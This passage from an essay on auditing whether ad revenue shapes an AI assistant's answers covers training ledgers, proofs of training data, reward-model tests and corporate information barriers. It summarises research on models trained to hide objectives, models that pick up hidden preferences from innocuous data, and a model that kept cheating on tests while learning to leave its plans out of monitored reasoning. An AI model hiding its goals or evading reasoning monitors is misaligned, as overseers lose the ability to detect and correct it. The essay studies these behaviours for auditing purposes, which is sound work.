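If someone deletes a line about purchase data from entry 40, the hash for entry 40 changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor recalculates the hashes and compares the last one with the recorded value. The auditor also checks that the listed documents match the dataset the company committed to, that the starting and finished weights match the ledger, and that the reported results agree with the entries.

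The company should give the ledger's latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Otherwise it could rewrite an earlier entry and recalculate the hashes from there on, and the chain would still look intact. Even a sound ledger cannot show that the records were true when written, only that they have not changed since.

### Proofs of training data

An auditor could check that the records are true by repeating the whole training run and seeing whether it produces the same model, but that takes as much computation as the original run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a procedure that needs less computation, and that an honest company will almost always pass and a company that lies about its data will almost always fail. They called this a proof of training data.

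The company first hashes its dataset and uses the result to set the random starting weights and the order of the data. If it later claims to have used data that differs by even one character, the order will no longer match. During training it saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The auditor receives the checkpoints, data and code, and can rerun the training between two checkpoints to see whether the second follows from the first.

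Rerunning training takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues added a test based on memorization. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows the advantage on the data that the company says it was trained on just before. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the new tests needed 1% of the training data and about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

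Researchers have defeated earlier schemes of this kind, and Choi and colleagues presented theirs as an opening proposal, not a provably secure method. It can miss small amounts of undeclared data. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because nobody knows the training data in advance. Companies commonly use reward models for reinforcement learning, so the method does not cover the stage where revenue could most easily become a training signal.

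*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a log that records every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. Each signed entry holds fingerprints of the step's data and of the weights before and after it, which makes it harder to hide a change between entries. Software then reruns a random sample of the steps. If it reruns 1% of them and the company has slipped undeclared data into 100 steps, the chance of rerunning at least one of those 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the company has done so in 300 steps, the chance is 95%.

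In tests, the method almost always detected undeclared additions large enough to be likely to affect the model. It made training at most 1.19 times slower for a model with about two billion weights. An auditor can also check whether the company trained on any of a particular set of data, such as a file of ad clicks the auditor already has. This probably wouldn't work if the company had first converted the clicks into a score.

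Liu and Sharma's faster version depends on a signing program that runs on the company's own computers, and they assume that the company can't forge the program's output. Their experiments covered ordinary training on text, with at most two graphics chips. The method should work for any training step that software can repeat exactly, but a version for later training would also have to record the model's answers, their scores, and where the scores came from.

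Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove facts about its training without showing anyone the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the company commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, such as a count of the training examples that mention Hilton. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies similar proofs to fine-tuning, the later stage of training, and ties them to data sources the company declares beforehand.

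Proofs of training are slow because training is much harder to prove than how a model produced an answer. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each training step for a model with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving a step for their two-billion-parameter model would take over three minutes.

None of these proofs shows that the declared data is free of commercial influence. A company could prove that it trained on a file of ratings even if those ratings came from people's purchases. The auditor therefore needs the inventory to establish where the ratings came from, as well as proof that the company used only those ratings.

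### Training the model twice

When the inventory contains a suspicious signal, the best way to find out whether it matters is to train the model twice, once with the signal and once without. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order. The auditor then asks both models the same questions, including open-ended ones such as how to keep fit over the winter, and compares how often they recommend buying something or name an advertiser.

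Removing the signal would also reduce the amount of training, which could change the answers by itself. A better control keeps the signal but attaches each purchase to a random conversation. Training varies from run to run, so one pair of runs, one with the real signal and one with the shuffled signal, is not enough. If the signal has no effect, the chance that six pairs all differ in the same direction is 1 in 32. With five pairs it is 1 in 16, which is weak evidence.

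A company can keep the cost down by repeating only the later training from a saved copy of the model. It could also use a smaller model, but finding no sign of revenue's influence there would be less reassuring, because El and Zou's two models responded very differently to the same training.

Paired runs can't reveal whether revenue affects which version the company releases, because that choice happens after training. To check this, the auditor needs the versions that the company rejected. Suppose the company has chosen among five versions on ten occasions. If revenue played no part, we would expect it to release the highest-earning version about twice. The probability of it releasing that version at least eight times by chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. A better assistant may also earn more, so the auditor would still have to read the records of those decisions and find out who set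 the launch metrics.

### Swapping names in the reward model

A reward model is easier to test than an assistant because it gives a number instead of a randomly varying answer. The auditor takes an answer that recommends an advertiser's hotel and makes a copy that names a hotel from a similar company that does not advertise, keeping the facts about price, location and quality the same. The reward model scores both answers, and the average difference over many such pairs shows whether it gives higher scores to answers that name advertisers.

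Suppose the auditor scores 500 pairs and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average difference is 1/√500, or 0.045. For a test with 5% significance and 80% power, the smallest gap the auditor can detect is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.125. This assumes that the pairs are independent, which they won't be if the auditor makes all 500 from a handful of answers.

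A gap of 0.125 sounds negligible. According to the formula for preferences, it means that the reward model would expect people to choose the advertiser's answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. But training can greatly magnify it. Companies usually limit how far a model can move from its earlier version, and the strength of that limit is a number called *β*. In the ideal case, a reward gap of *g* multiplies the odds that the assistant names the advertiser by

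e^(*g*/*β*).

A gap of 0.125 raises a brand's mention rate from 20% to about 24% if *β* is 0.5, and to about 47% if *β* is 0.1. These figures assume ideal training, and real training usually has a smaller effect. But an auditor who accepted 500 pairs because the detectable gap looked small could still miss a very large effect.

The auditor should therefore start from the largest acceptable change in the answers and work backwards to the gap the test must detect. To keep a 20% mention rate from rising above 22% when *β* is 0.1, the gap must stay below about 0.012. Detecting a gap that small takes around 54,000 pairs, and ruling it out with an equivalence test takes around 59,000. Scoring that many short answers takes little compute and software can do the swapping, but writing enough different answers is harder.

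Fame can produce the same gap as money, because the people whose ratings trained the reward model may prefer brands they know. If the company still has a reward model from before it sold ads, the auditor can run the same pairs through both models. A gap that grew from 0.05 to 0.2 for companies that became advertisers, but not for others, would be much more suspicious than a constant gap of 0.2. The old reward model can also help detect influence that doesn't involve names. For example, the auditor can check whether the difference in score between advice to clean a dishwasher's filter and advice to replace the dishwasher has changed since the ads began.

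### Why removing sponsors' names is not enough

Models can pick up preferences from training data that appears to have nothing to do with them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Removing every example that mentions an advertiser would therefore not rule out commercial influence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained that users have no access to ChatGPT's training data, but even someone with access could read every line and miss such an influence.

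In the usual experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and use the rest to train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student then chose cats in 91.1% of its responses. The original model did so in 3.1%, and a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher did so in 2.9%, so the training procedure alone did not create the preference.

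Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, but not when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also tended to weaken or vanish when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. They concluded it was too fragile to pass on traits reliably.

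Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). When they trained students on 25,800 lists of numbers, those with all their weights trained named the cat as their favourite animal only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for those with the smallest adapter. But training all the weights could also pass on the preference with far more data. AI companies do use far more data, so a small experiment that fails to pass on a preference is not very reassuring.

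A company's new model often has different starting weights than its old one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences can still pass between such models, but usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students showed the preference more than any control did, and the typical rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, 19% did, and the typical rise was under one point.

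Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next word. Companies increasingly use this method. The teacher's preference still passed to the student, even though someone reading the training text would see nothing the teacher wrote. Removing the names of animals from the teacher's probabilities sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it when the two models were the same.

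For a company that trains on human ratings, the most relevant experiment in Feng and colleagues' paper involves no new text at all. A model with a hidden instruction *s* helps choose which existing ratings to keep. For a question *p* with a preferred answer *r*⁺ and a rejected answer *r*⁻, the selection score is

*w* = [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*)].

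A pair of answers scores high when the hidden instruction makes the model lean further towards the answer people already preferred. The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs, and a student model trained on them could acquire the preference in the hidden instruction. Every rating in such a dataset can be genuine, so if a model that favoured one hotel chain selected a company's ratings, an auditor could in principle find no false rating and no mention of a hotel.

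These experiments implanted preferences for things like animals, trees and countries, so it is uncertain how easily a preference for a sponsor would spread the same way. They still show that an auditor has to know which models wrote, rated or selected the training data, and how the company trained those models. If an earlier model is suspect, the company can redo its data preparation with a model from before it sold ads and compare the results in paired runs.

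Feng and colleagues also found that many of their student models answered a one-word question about their favourite animal with "Qwen", the name of the model, but mentioned the animal in stories and other everyday answers. An auditor who only asked an assistant to name its favourite hotel might therefore miss a preference that would appear when it planned a family's holiday.

### Looking for a hidden objective in the finished model

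An auditor can also look for a preference in the finished model without knowing how it might have got there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then tried to identify the objective, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only chat with the model. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, but the result supports asking for more than chat access.

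Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these resemble commercial influence, such as a subtle bias towards self-promotion and a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

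Auditing succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which had another model write many document openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did less well overall but sometimes helped. One raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16. For the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

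At these rates, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden preference for sponsors. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that it has one. If the investigation would detect such a preference 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the auditor's estimate only to 6.7%. With a 58% detection rate, the estimate falls to 4.5%.

An auditor checking a separation promise has an easier task in one respect, because they already know what kind of preference to look for. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But the researchers deliberately gave each model a distinct behaviour, which may be easier to find than a slight preference that built up over several rounds of training. One of the tools, designed to make models more honest, also produced false leads, because it often led models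 to admit to faults they did not have.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model wrote that it was choosing a hotel because the chain advertises, that would be strong evidence of influence, but reasoning that doesn't mention a sponsor is much weaker evidence that there was none. In the drug study, the models' reasons mentioned the ad in fewer than a third of responses. Training can make the reasoning even less informative.

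In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. They used a second model to read the first model's reasoning, and lowered the first model's score when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but still cheated often. If a company penalised any mention of sponsors in a model's reasoning, the model could likewise stop mentioning them but still favour them. The inventory should therefore record whether any training signal has scored the model's written reasoning. If one has, the auditor should give little weight to reasoning that shows no sign of sponsor influence.

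## How to examine the organisation behind the promise

An auditor may find from training records that a company kept releasing whichever version of its model earned the most, but the records won't show why. To find out, someone has to learn what the people who chose those versions knew, how the company paid them and who could overrule them. Banks and credit-rating agencies separate analysts from sales staff with information barriers, rules and controls that stop one part of a firm from influencing or informing another. Newspapers applied the same idea when they kept ad salesmen from hiring or firing reporters.

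An examiner of an AI company would start with the reporting lines. The ad team and the model team always share a boss at some level, if only the chief executive, but nobody responsible for ad revenue should be able to promote or dismiss the people who build the model. The examiner would then ask for the record of each release, including who approved it, who could have refused and which numbers they saw. The examiner would also check how staff are paid. A bonus tied to ad revenue is an obvious problem, and a bonus tied to messages per user may have much the same effect.

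It also matters which revenue figures reach the model teams. A quarterly total is of little use to those teams, but a chart of ad revenue by type of answer would show them which answers to encourage to raise revenue. The organisation should log each request from the ad side and what happened to it. Staff who object need to be able to raise the matter with somebody who doesn't gain from the revenue, and they need protection when they do.

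A company can have all these arrangements on paper and still let revenue influence its decisions, so the examiner should also read internal messages. Outsiders rarely see such messages, but an American antitrust case against Google made some of Google's public.

### Google Search in 2019

Google sells ads beside its search results and promises that advertisers cannot pay for a higher position in the unpaid results. Ben Gomes, who ran search from 2018 to 2020, repeated that promise under oath in October 2023, according to the transcript in The Capitol Forum's *USA v Google* (2023). But he added that the search and ads teams work on the same page and build one product. Google generally earns more when people search more, and in early 2019 the number of searches was growing more slowly than the company had forecast.

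On February 1, Google's finance staff asked the search team to raise its targets for daily users in the United States and Germany by a few million, to match the assumptions behind the sales staff's quotas. In *Getting ridiculous*, an email thread from that week, Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019) discussed how to respond. Shashi Thakur, a senior search engineer, pointed out that people often need fewer queries when a search engine improves, because they find what they want sooner. Nick Fox, the head of product for search, compared Google to a factory in which the ads team set the price of each widget and the search team controlled how many it made. He thought the ads team felt that the search team was not doing enough to increase the quantity. Fox believed the search team's approach was right but wondered whether such requests were now part of the job.

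The company had also drafted a goal of increasing commercial queries by 2% that year. A colleague, Ellen West, asked for the query figures to be removed because a leak might raise investors' expectations. The version meant for the whole company mentioned only improving search for people with "commercial intent", but Thakur thought search and ads should keep the fuller version as their shared goal. An examiner who relied on the company-wide goals would have missed the number that the two teams were arguing about.

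On February 5, ads executive Jerry Dischler and a colleague declared a "Code Yellow", Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention. In *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), Dischler blamed slow query growth, late revenue launches and weak spending by some advertisers. He asked the search and Chrome browser teams to investigate the missing queries. He also asked the recipients to keep the message to themselves, partly because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue. Most search engineers could therefore have truthfully told an examiner that nobody had mentioned revenue to them.

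Gomes wrote to Fox early the next morning that search was "getting too close to the money". He thought it was appropriate for his team to help investigate lost queries, but not lost revenue.

The Code Yellow ended after seven weeks, when revenue had recovered. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads, told Gomes that queries were still weak and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". Gomes drafted an annoyed reply saying that search could easily increase queries in ways that were bad for users, such as by turning off spelling correction. He wrote that using queries as a launch metric would have "a subtly bad effect" even if nobody chose to do anything bad. He testified that he didn't believe he had sent the reply.

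#### The address bar

The clearest conflict between revenue and users involved Chrome. The Chrome team had changed the browser's address bar in a way that reduced searches, with approval from all the teams, including ads. About seven months later, in *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), an email thread from April and May, executives discussed undoing the change. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that they all agreed undoing it would be worse for users. He offered other changes that would bring in more searches, some of which he expected users to like.

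Dischler thought these would not be enough. He wrote that without more queries, the sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter and the share price would fall. He asked his colleagues "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" and whether it was worth reconsidering the rollback. He explained that he had not pushed harder because he admired Google's "pure approach" and did not want to poison any team's culture. The thread ends without an answer to his question.

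Sabharwal had already conceded in writing that, with hindsight, Google would probably not have launched the address bar changes until it could balance them with others that increased queries. Google would have delayed an improvement for its users because it reduced searches, without any advertiser asking it to.

#### Google's account

Google says none of this affected search results. The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that neither the ad systems nor the ads shown for a query affect the unpaid results. Gomes testified that he wrote his email at six in the morning, frustrated about one target, and that he would never have considered turning off spelling correction. He also said that the ads team wanted to keep users for the long run just as much as he did.

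Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a presentation from that April, supports part of this account. It lists "church/state separation" between search and ads as important to maintain, especially for ranking, and calls revenue "a motivator, not a decider". But it names the heads of search and ads as joint owners of a commercial goal, and describes the two teams planning new ad formats together from the start.

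*In Response To Google*, by the technology writer Ed Zitron, quotes Dischler's testimony that the search team takes no data from the ads team for ranking, and dismisses it as semantics because the ads team had clearly pressured the search team. Zitron is right about the pressure. He also suspects that a ranking update in March 2019 brought back sites Google had earlier demoted, though the evidence for this is weaker. One analysis found that 75% of the sites that gained from the update had lost ground in earlier ones, but that would also happen if Google were correcting its own mistakes. Google called the suspicion baseless, and none of these exhibits shows anyone changing the ranking for money.

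Google's statement about its systems may well be accurate, even though the emails show that revenue influenced decisions about the product. A promise worded like OpenAI's, that "ads" do not influence answers, could also be accurate while revenue influences product decisions.

#### Why testing the results would have missed it

A comparison of Google's results with and without ads in the spring of 2019 would have shown no difference, because the executives were arguing about features that users got whether or not they saw an ad. A few people noticed when Chrome tested the rollback on them and discussed it on Reddit, but they took it for a bug. They could have learned the reason only from the emails. Users have even less to notice when a company delays an improvement.

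ChatGPT's ads appear beneath its replies, so OpenAI could face the same conflict. If one reply in ten carries an ad, a user who needs three replies to solve a problem sees 0.3 ads on average, while a user who needs only one sees 0.1. A company that used messages per user to decide which version of an assistant to launch would tend to favour the one that takes more replies to solve a problem, even if everyone involved wanted to help.

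Gomes and Raghavan eventually agreed to count "semantic user needs", which group similar searches, instead of queries. Somebody who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" makes two queries but has one need, so search no longer lost credit for answering at the first attempt. Gomes was well placed to insist on this because he and Raghavan held equal rank and both reported to the chief executive. He left the job about a year later, and Raghavan became head of both search and ads. An examiner should treat a change in reporting lines like this as seriously as a change to the software.

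### Stock analysts

Investment banks faced a similar conflict during the dot-com boom. Their analysts advised investors which shares to buy, while their bankers earned fees from the companies that issued those shares. Regulators alleged that bankers had influenced analysts' pay, implicitly promised clients favourable research and helped decide which companies analysts covered, according to a later presentation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Ten firms settled for about $1.4 billion in the Global Research Settlement of 2003, and two more joined in 2004.

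The firms also had to reorganise. The SEC's *Addendum A*, which sets out the terms, required separate reporting lines, separate premises and a research budget set without bankers' involvement. Bankers could not influence analysts' pay, and pay could not depend on banking revenue. A significant part of their pay had to reflect measured quality and accuracy, such as how well the analyst's recommendations had performed. Managers had to write down the criteria in advance and the reasons for each decision afterwards, and a committee of the parent company's board reviewed the process every year.

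The rules covered contact between bankers and analysts in just as much detail. A banker who wanted an analyst's view of a deal had to go through research management or have a lawyer or compliance officer in the room, an arrangement known as chaperoning. When a committee considered whether the bank should take on a deal, analysts had to have a chance to speak without the bankers present. Firms also had to log certain conversations. Bankers and analysts could still talk about anything unrelated to their work.

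The terms left one large gap. Analysts' pay could still depend on the whole firm's results, so they could share in the profits if banking did well. A company can hardly avoid this link altogether, but it limits what any pay rule can achieve.

#### Whether the barrier worked

The evidence is fairly encouraging. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, though they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations about it. Recommendations overall also became less informative to investors, possibly because of the reforms.

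*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compared banks that had settled with banks that had not. Bias in favour of clients fell substantially at the banks that settled but persisted at the others, although industry rules on analysts applied to both. This suggests that the settlement had an effect beyond that of the ordinary rules. We can't tell from the study which part of the settlement reduced the bias, because the same banks had also paid large fines and knew that regulators were watching them.

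The settlement's special terms have now ended. In 2010 a court removed provisions that industry rules already covered, but refused to let bankers and analysts discuss market trends without a chaperone, according to Cydney Posner of the law firm Cooley. In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the remaining terms, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and the court has since approved the change. Stock analysts remain subject to Rule 2241 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The rule still bars bankers from supervising analysts or influencing their pay and requires information barriers, but it lets firms decide when chaperones are appropriate. FINRA plans to streamline its research rules further, according to freewritings.law's *FINRA Forward* (2026).

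Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected to losing the chaperones. In reply, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, argues in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's rules cover more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement, and that regulators brought none of their later cases under the settlement. He adds that analysts at several settlement firms improperly helped to solicit business on one share offering while the settlement was in force. He is right that a barrier for every firm is better than one for a dozen. But a rule can work by discouraging breaches, so a lack of cases proves little. Cook also does not address the finding that bias persisted at the banks outside the settlement.

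### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Their position is closer to an AI company's than stock research is, because the same firm sells the service and makes the judgement, and the paying customer wants a particular answer. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress and the SEC left that payment model in place and required barriers inside the agencies.

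An SEC rule adopted in 2014 bars a credit rating agency from issuing or keeping a rating if anyone who helped to determine it also took part in sales or was influenced by sales considerations. The second condition is unusually broad because it applies even when an analyst favours a client on their own initiative, which a ban on contact with sales staff would not prevent.

In 2022 S&P, one of the largest rating agencies, paid $20 million to settle charges under the rule. Its commercial staff had pressed analysts to rate a mortgage security in line with early feedback to the issuer, even though that feedback contained a calculation error. S&P had reported the matter to the SEC itself. Messages between the commercial staff and the analysts were central to the case, as messages were in Google's. An outsider who saw only the rating would have had little reason to suspect the pressure.

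When an analyst leaves for a company they recently helped to rate, the agency must also review the analyst's work from their final year and correct any rating that a conflict of interest influenced. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) shows why this is worth doing. It found that departing analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did, but not the other companies they covered.

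The SEC must examine every registered credit rating agency at least once a year, including how it handles conflicts of interest and complaints, and publish a summary of the findings. These summaries have generally described problems without naming the agency responsible, which limits what the public can learn from them.

### The same rules in an AI company

Most of these rules have a fairly direct equivalent for an AI company that sells ads.

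| Subject | Rule in finance | Equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Analysts' pay cannot depend on banking revenue, and managers record their reasons | Model teams' bonuses depend on measured answer quality, not on ad revenue or anything that closely tracks it |
| Contact | A compliance officer sits in when bankers consult analysts | Ad staff send requests about answers through a logged channel, run by somebody who can refuse |
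| Influence | An agency cannot keep a rating that sales considerations affected | The company retests or withdraws a release if revenue affected the decision |
| Departures | The agency reviews a departing analyst's recent ratings | The company reviews recent decisions by anyone who moves to the ad team or to a large advertiser |
| Inspection | A regulator examines every agency each year | An outside body examines the company each year, without waiting for a complaint |

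The comparison has limits. An analyst's report is about one company, so an investigator can ask who influenced it, but a change to a model affects millions of answers on many subjects, and the people who made it may not have had any product in mind. A complete ban on contact between the ad and model teams would also be impractical, because they have to agree on matters such as keeping ads away from sensitive conversations. The settlement's approach of allowing supervised contact suits them better.

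Shares are a bigger problem because employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in the company's stock, which may rise if advertising does well. Rules on bonuses don't remove that incentive. The best remedy is probably to measure commercial influence in each release before approving it, so that approval doesn't depend on the good intentions of people who stand to gain.

### Hitzig's case for binding oversight

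Google set its own rules for separating search from ads, and its executives could decide how closely to follow them in a bad quarter. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, expects the same to happen there. She resigned in February 2026, as the company began testing ads, and explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*.

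Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's principles, but she worried that advertising would give it ever stronger reasons to override them later. She pointed to Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then withdrew those commitments. She did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise, and she does not think ads are wrong in themselves.

She proposed three alternatives. First, OpenAI could fund free access with money from businesses that use AI for valuable work, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas. Second, if it did sell ads, it could accept binding, independent oversight of how it uses personal data. Her precedents were German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on particular posts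 Meta has agreed to follow. Third, it could hand control of users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to those users. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets its members decide whether researchers may use their health data.

The precedents show that companies can operate under outside constraints, but none has served quite this purpose. Volkswagen had workers on its supervisory board throughout the years it cheated on diesel emissions tests. Workers may care about jobs and profits as much as managers do, and at an AI company many of them own shares. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but its advice on wider policy is not binding, and choosing a launch metric would be a policy decision. MIDATA is small and does not have to pay for a service with a billion users.

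Hitzig's proposals also deal mainly with the use of personal data. A board that fully controlled that data could prevent intrusive targeting but still have no say over training or releases. To protect answers as well, it would need access to launch metrics and the power to stop a release. OpenAI could reasonably object that giving outsiders this veto would slow urgent fixes, but it could limit the veto to changes that measurably affect what the assistant recommends.

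The Google emails give her argument about incentives some support. By 2019, Google had kept search separate from advertising for about two decades, and executives on both sides said they valued the separation. They still discussed whether to make the product worse to improve the quarter's results.

### Who could enforce the promise

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above management that is supposed to protect a public purpose. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the October 2025 restructuring, it appoints and can remove the directors of the company that runs ChatGPT. A committee of the foundation can also halt a model's release on safety or security grounds.

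The foundation therefore has power over commercial influence, but it is mostly indirect. It could replace directors who allowed sponsors to shape answers. Its committee could stop a release for that reason only if the influence counted as a safety problem. A preference for certain hotels probably wouldn't, though a preference for certain drugs might. The foundation also received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, so it gains when advertising succeeds. It intends to spend the money on good causes, but because it needs the income, it is not a disinterested judge of the source.

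Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, as Fortune reported in October 2026 from Anthropic's filing to go public. The stock rule gives the trustees less reason than OpenAI's foundation has to welcome extra revenue. But the trust's main power is over who sits on the board, and the company's founders control most other votes. If Anthropic began training Claude to favour its own products, the trustees could elect different directors, provided somebody told them. Neither company has publicly given its trust or foundation a specific duty to look for commercial influence, or staff to do it.

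### What OpenAI tells its models about revenue

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In editions from 2025, OpenAI told its models not to pursue revenue or sales for the company as a goal in itself. This commitment is useful, and it is broader than the promise about ads because it also covers OpenAI's own subscriptions.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is specifically about revenue, though a model that quietly steered its user towards a sponsor would violate at least the first and third. An examiner should check whether the new version keeps the explicit instruction about revenue, because a specific rule is easier to test than a general value.

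Both editions of the Model Spec set rules for the model, not for the people who train it and decide what to release. Even so, the Model Spec is most useful to an examiner as a standard for the staff. If OpenAI says that its models should not pursue revenue, someone who finds revenue in a training signal or a launch metric can object by citing that published rule.

### Whether staff can report a breach

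Employees are the most likely to discover that revenue has influenced a release, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has raised doubts about what happens to those who speak up. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

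The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Although the case was not about advertising, it bears on any report of commercial influence, because the evidence would almost certainly be sensitive. An employee who found that the company had based a release decision on ad revenue would need to show somebody the launch metrics, and one who found a secret deal would need to show the contract. Even if OpenAI treated the three researchers fairly, colleagues who are unsure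 what they may share, and with whom, will be slower to come forward.

California forbids employers to punish workers for telling a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. A false promise about advertising could qualify, because American law prohibits deceiving consumers. The state's newer protections for AI workers mainly concern catastrophic risks and would not cover a bias towards one brand of running shoe. An employee who goes to a journalist or an outside researcher has much less legal protection than one who goes to a regulator.

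People who leave can speak more freely, as Hitzig did. But until 2024 OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It has since released them from those terms. Former employees also lose access to the records, and their knowledge soon goes out of date.

To be believed, a company could name someone outside it to receive reports about commercial influence, state in writing which records staff may show that person, and promise not to punish anyone who does so in good faith. An examiner should then ask how many reports arrived, what the company changed as a result, and whether the people who made them still work there. If none arrived, the examiner should interview staff privately, because either nothing was wrong or people may have been afraid to report it.

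## What an outside attestation can and cannot certify

Few users will replay a company's logs or read its release records, so most can benefit from that evidence only if someone independent examines it and signs a conclusion. Accountants call this an attestation. As with a newsroom's certificate, its value depends on what it covers.

### What an attestation contains

The company makes a claim and takes responsibility for it, and an outside auditor tests the claim against criteria, the rules for deciding whether it is true. ISAE 3000, the main international standard for this kind of work, requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor who has no such criteria should turn the job down. The report states the period it covers, the evidence, the level of assurance and any exceptions.

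Auditors offer two standard levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is correct "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often relying on interviews and comparisons of figures, and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong. Suppose a hidden rule changes one request in 1,000. An auditor who replayed 300 requests would miss it about 74% of the time, and could then truthfully report that nothing had come to light. An auditor who replayed 10,000 would almost certainly find it.

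Auditors disregard errors too small to be "material", so the criteria should define that word, preferably with a number, like the margin in an equivalence test.

An attestation that a company keeps its commercial interests separate from its assistant's answers needs to cover a period of time, because a company can prepare for an inspection on a known date. Accountants who report on the security of cloud services issue two types of report. Type 1 covers how a firm has designed its controls at one date, while Type 2, the kind needed here, covers whether those controls worked over several months.

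An attestation for one part of such a promise might read as follows. The company, dates and figures are fictional.

> Northfield AI claims that from January 1 to June 30, 2027, no bid or payment from any business changed what its assistant received before it answered logged-in users in Germany, including standing instructions, saved memories, search results, product listings and the list of tools. We replayed recorded requests without the ad system, advertiser lists or payment data, and counted any difference in this material as a breach. We found none in 10,000 requests chosen at random from the complete log, or in 30 more for each of the 2,000 largest advertisers. We also planted three faults, which the replay detected, and reviewed every change to the relevant code, settings and permissions. We did not examine how the company trained the model, ads that users chose to share with the assistant,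 or March 9 to 11, for which the company had no logs. In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects (reasonable assurance), though we could have missed a breach affecting fewer than 0.03% of requests, or fewer than a tenth of those relevant to one of the 2,000 advertisers.

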